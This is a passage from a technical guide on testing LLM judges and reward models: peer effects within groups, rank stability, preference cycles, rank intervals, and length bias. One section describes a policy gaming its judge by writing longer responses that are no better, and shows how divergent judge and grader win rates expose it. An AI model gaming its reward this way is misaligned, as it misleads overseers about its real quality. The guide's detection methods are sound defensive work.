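A nonzero coefficient on the groupmates doesn't prove that they influence the score. If the judge is more lenient on prompts where responses are typically better, by half a point for each point of quality, the groupmates' coefficient in the regression for the average score rises from 0 to +0.39. This happens because good groupmates are more common on prompts where the judge is lenient, and the response benefits from the same leniency.

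With 50 labelled prompts, the standard error of this coefficient is about 0.14, so the engineer would probably detect the effect but could easily misread it. Treating the 400 responses as independent would give a standard error of 0.09, which is too small because all eight responses to a prompt share a shock. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* accounts for this by resampling whole questions in its bootstrap.

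Adding a separate constant for each prompt would remove the leniency, but the test would then need at least two groups per prompt. Within a single group, a better response automatically has worse groupmates, so the regression can't separate the two effects. The policy could write 16 responses, and the program could split them at random into two groups of eight before the judge reads them. Both groups would face the same leniency, and chance alone would determine each response's groupmates.

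*Estimation and Inference for Peer Effects under Conditional Random Assignment* (Zeng, 2026) analyses this design, which economists use to study roommates and study groups. One difficulty, which economists call the reflection problem, is that influence runs both ways. If one agent's heavy use of a search service slows a second agent, the second may retry its searches and slow the first. Zeng's method separates the effect of what groupmates are like from the effect of how they perform. In data on university students' personality, the first effect was positive for some traits, and the second was negative and partly offset it.

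Zeng's method assumes that no shock hits only one group, unless the analyst has an outside source of variation in the groupmates' results. If the search service fails while the second group is running, all eight scores fall together, which looks the same as mutual influence.

The obvious test of whether the split was random is biased. It regresses each response's quality on its groupmates' mean quality, after removing the prompt's average. Because no response can be its own groupmate, a random split of 16 responses into two groups of eight gives a coefficient of −0.78. *Peer Effects in Labor Market Training* (2022) corrects for this by adding the mean of the pool the peers came from to the regression, and its coefficients then lie between −0.002 and +0.001. That correction fails if every prompt has the same number of responses, but Zeng's method still works.

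A simpler test relies only on the random split. If groupmates have no influence, each response would have received the same score in either group. The program can therefore redraw the split thousands of times while keeping the scores fixed, and count how often the groupmates' coefficient is at least as large as the one observed. *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (2019) develops such tests.

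Averages can hide influence that changes direction. A few agents that search heavily might fill a shared cache and help the others, while many might exhaust the request limit and harm them. A straight line fitted to these results could be flat even though the agents affect each other. *A Nonparametric Test for Cross-Unit Spillovers* (Comola, Comunello and Gupta, 2026) fits an ordinary regression that assumes no influence between units, then checks whether its errors vary with the peers' traits or results, using a flexible curve. Applied to four earlier studies, including one of professional golfers and one of university roommates, the test often found influence that straight-line tests had missed. It doesn't show the shape of the influence. The recommended rule counts a positive result from any of three versions of the test as evidence of influence, which can raise the rate of false alarms.

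### Recomputing ranks with other peers

Even with a perfect judge, a response's reward can depend heavily on which peers it is compared with. A response of median quality beats each random peer half the time, so its win rate against seven of them has a standard deviation of 0.19. To measure this effect with a real judge, an engineer can sample a few dozen extra responses to some prompts, draw many sets of seven peers for the same response, and recompute its reward each time.

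Leaving out some peers and ranking the remaining responses again tests whether their order changes. Kendall's tau compares the two orders by taking the number of pairs in the same order, subtracting the number in the opposite order, and dividing by the total number of pairs. If the program ranks responses by separate scores, the remaining ones always keep their order and tau is 1, so the test is informative only if the judge compares responses with each other.

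Suppose the judge compares all pairs of eight responses, A to H, and always picks the earlier letter, except that G and H both beat A. B comes first with six wins, while A and C tie with five. Without G and H, A beats everyone and comes first. Of the 15 pairs among the remaining six responses, 13 keep their order, one reverses and one was tied, so tau is $(13-1)/15 = 0.8$. An engineer would repeat this, leaving out each response and each pair of responses in turn, and report the lowest tau as well as the average. An order that hardly changes may still be wrong, because all the peers come from the same policy.

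### Counting cycles and measuring their size

The win counts also give the number of cyclic triples. If response $i$ wins $w_i$ of its comparisons with the other $N-1$ responses, the number is

$$\binom{N}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}$$

In the example this is $56 - 46 = 10$, or 18% of the triples, compared with 25% for coin flips.

The rate of cycles expected by chance depends on how the verdicts arise. *TASTE* (2026), a study of designers' preferences among AI-generated designs, used a rate of 21.1% for raters who choose at random. On all nine criteria, cycles were no more common than that. *TASTE* concludes that the designers shared a weak common order and didn't belong to factions with different tastes. That conclusion is too strong, because factions don't always cause cycles. If 60% of raters prefer the order ABC and 40% prefer CBA, the majority verdicts follow ABC and contain no cycle.

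Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, criticise cycle counts because a higher count doesn't necessarily mean the preferences are further from a consistent order. They use the Hodge decomposition, which splits the results into a part explained by giving each response a single score and a part made up only of cycles.

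The calculation starts from repeated comparisons. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share that $i$ wins against $j$, and convert it to log-odds, $m_{ij} = \log\big(p_{ij}/(1-p_{ij})\big)$. If the judge has compared all pairs, the score of each response is its average log-odds, counting zero for itself:

$$s_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j m_{ij}, \qquad m_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + z_{ij}$$

The difference $s_i - s_j$ is the consistent part, and the remainder $z_{ij}$ is the cyclic part. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, and A beats C in 60%.

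| Pair | Observed win rate (%) | Win rate from the scores alone (%) | Cyclic part, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 70 | 60 | +0.43 |
| B against C | 70 | 60 | +0.43 |
| C against A | 40 | 30 | +0.43 |

A wins both its comparisons, so this triple isn't cyclic and a count of cyclic triples would miss it. But compared with what the scores alone predict, the judge still leans towards A over B, B over C and C over A. This cyclic part is orthogonal to the part the scores predict, so their squares add up to the total, and the cyclic part makes up 35% of it.

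The method needs repeated comparisons. If the program codes each single verdict as +1 or −1 instead of using log-odds, even a perfectly consistent order of eight responses appears to be 25% cyclic. With only a few repeats, some win rates will be 0% or 100%, which have infinite log-odds. Okahara and colleagues avoid this with a Bayesian model that shrinks the cyclic part towards zero unless the data support it.

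If some pairs were not compared, a further part appears, consisting of inconsistencies around longer loops that the compared triples can't account for. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008), which introduced the method to ranking, calls this part harmonic.

*Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) provides a test of whether the cyclic part is larger than noise would produce. It applies to comparisons that yield a margin, such as the difference between two scores. The test fits one score per response, squares the gap between each pair's average margin and the fitted difference, multiplies each square by the pair's number of comparisons, and adds up the results. For a complete round-robin of eight responses with normally distributed noise and no real cycles, the total averages 21 times the noise variance and exceeds 32.7 times that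 variance only 5% of the time. In simulations, tests of this kind detected cycles much more often than the classical test based on counting triples.

The number 21 is the 28 pairs minus the seven differences needed to place eight responses on a scale. A Swiss tournament compares 12 pairs, which leaves only five for the test. Comparing seven responses with one anchor leaves none, so the fit is always perfect. Singh and Davidov prove that no such design can reveal a cycle. An engineer who trains with a single anchor therefore needs comparisons outside training to find out whether using only one is safe.

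### Confidence intervals for ranks

*Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) builds confidence intervals for ranks from tests between pairs of models. The best rank a model could have is one plus the number of models that are significantly better. The worst is the number of models minus those that are significantly worse. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) similarly treats the order of two models as unresolved if the confidence interval for the difference between them includes zero.

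The same method works for responses in a group. In the invented data, an average of four scores has a standard error of 0.5. For 95% confidence in all 28 pairwise comparisons at once, two averages must differ by at least 2.2 points. In a typical group, the averages range from about 1.6 points above the mean to 1.6 below it. The top response could have any rank from 1 to 6, and the middle four could have any rank. Telling the best two responses apart would take about 60 scores for each.

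Training can still use such ranks because the errors average out over many groups, but the order within any one group is unreliable. The intervals are more useful for comparing finished models, which are each tested on hundreds of prompts. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) combines intervals from at least three tasks to predict a model's rank on a new task. None of these intervals accounts for a judge's consistent preferences, so more prompts can produce a narrow interval around the wrong rank.

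### Win rate against trusted quality

To detect gaming, the engineer must track both the judge's verdicts and a trusted measure of quality. The win rate within groups doesn't help because it stays at 50%. Suppose the engineer saves responses from the starting policy in the invented data set and compares later versions with them, using one judge score per response. Graders also compare 400 pairs at each step.

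| Training step | Added length, in standard deviations | Win rate from the judge (%) | Win rate from graders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 0.5 | 65 | 66 |
| 400 | 2 | 80 | 72 |
| 600 | 4 | 90 | 69 |

After step 400, the policy's responses get longer but no better. Its win rate with the graders falls by 3 points, which is no larger than the standard error of that change, so 400 pairs are too few to confirm a decline. But the gap of more than 20 points between the judge and the graders at step 600 is clear.

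Noise normally pulls a judge's win rate towards 50%. This is why the judge's win rate is slightly below the graders' at step 200, even though the judge already gives a small length bonus. If the two win rates start out similar and the judge's climbs well above the graders', the policy is probably exploiting the judge. Comparing the win rates can't detect tricks that also fool the graders.

### Length and style at equal quality

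A regression can identify what the policy is exploiting. *CoEval* (2026) correlates length with the judge's score and bootstraps the confidence interval. In the invented data, the within-prompt correlation between length and the average of four scores is 0.45. This correlation alone doesn't prove a bias, because longer answers may be better.

Adding the human rating to the regression controls for response quality. The coefficient on length is then 0.5 points per standard deviation, with a standard error of about 0.03, which matches the bonus. The same regression works for any feature that a program can measure, such as the number of headings or confident phrases.

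The graders' ratings have to be reliable, or the regression can find a length bias in a judge that has none. Suppose length and quality have a correlation of 0.5 and the judge scores quality perfectly. If the ratings have a reliability of only 0.6, the regression still gives length a coefficient of 0.24 standard deviations of quality, because length predicts some of the quality that the noisy ratings miss.

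Editing the responses avoids this problem. The engineer can make a response longer or more confident without changing its content and have the judge score it again, as Tripathi and colleagues did with style. However, it is hard to change one feature without changing others. Both methods also miss any feature that nobody thought to test.

### A judge and reference set that training never uses

The engineer should also keep one judge and one set of reference responses out of training. If the policy's win rate rises with the training judge but not with the separate judge, the improvement is probably specific to the training judge. The separate judge should come from a different model family, and the engineer shouldn't use it to choose between versions of the policy.

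Results from different judges should stay separate because averaging them can hide disagreement. Li and Ni show this effect with two settings of a benchmark rather than two judges. On a set of science questions, one model trailed another by 3.8 points with no solved examples in the prompt but led by 16.6 points with two. They found 16 such reversals across four benchmarks, and averaging the two settings produced a single winner in 15 of them.

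A separate judge costs much less than human graders, but it can share the training judge's biases, as WritingBench's high score for the self-justifying writing model suggests.

### Why ranking accuracy predicts training poorly

Engineers often choose a judge or reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of labelled examples in which it gives the preferred response the highest score. In the invented data, the average of four scores ranks 78% of pairs within a group the same way the graders do. One might expect a judge with 85% accuracy to train a better model.

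In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models. They measured improvement with another reward model that they hadn't used in training. The correlation between ranking accuracy and improvement was below 0.4 and sometimes negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so the exact values are unreliable. But the relationship was also weak with other prompts and with a different model measuring the improvement.

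Shang and colleagues explain that some scoring errors matter much more than others. If a bad response is scored too high but still below the policy's average reward, training will generally make it less likely anyway. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

An error in the reward can even help training. Suppose the policy writes an excellent response 1% of the time, a mediocre one 20% of the time and a bad one 79% of the time. Their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average reward is −0.62. If the policy has one adjustable number per response, training changes each number in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage.

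| Reward for the mediocre response | Push on the excellent response | Push on the mediocre response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, which is correct | +0.016 | +0.284 |
| −1, which is wrong | +0.020 | −0.004 |

With the correct reward, the probability of the mediocre response grows more than 17 times as fast as that of the excellent one, and the policy can get stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the excellent response is rare enough at the start. The wrong reward moves the policy directly towards the excellent response.

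Ranking doesn't prevent this. If the reward is the win rate against the same policy, the mediocre response still grows about 16 times as fast at first, because it beats the bad responses that make up most of the competition.

Shang and colleagues propose harm-aware ranking accuracy, which doesn't count errors that are unlikely to do harm. The ordinary measure counts an example as correct if every rejected response scores below the preferred one. The harm-aware version also counts it as correct if every rejected response scores below the policy's average reward. The harm-aware version usually predicted the results better than the ordinary one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4. The engineer also has to recalculate it as training changes the policy's average reward. For now, a short training run with trusted ratings at the end is a better way to choose between judges than any accuracy figure.

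### Which test for which distortion

| Distortion | Test | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Judge noise | Reliability from repeated scores, within prompts | Consistent errors, which raise reliability |
| Common shock | Variance of the gap between mean score and mean rating | Leniency that the graders share |
| Unequal effect of a new judge version | Both versions score the same stored responses | Features missing from the stored responses |
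| Groupmates' influence | Two random groups per prompt, with a regression or a redrawn split | Shocks that hit only one group |
| Choice of peers | Ranks with peers left out or resampled, compared by Kendall's tau | Weaknesses that all the peers share |
| Cycles | Hodge decomposition and a test of the cyclic part | Any design with a single anchor |
| Uncertain ranks | Confidence intervals from tests between pairs | The judge's consistent preferences |
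| Length or style bonus | Regression on the feature and the human rating, or edited responses | Untested features and unreliable ratings |
| Gaming during training | Win rates from the judge, graders and a separate judge | Tricks that work on all of them |
| Poor choice of judge | Harm-aware ranking accuracy, then a short training run | Problems that appear only in longer training |
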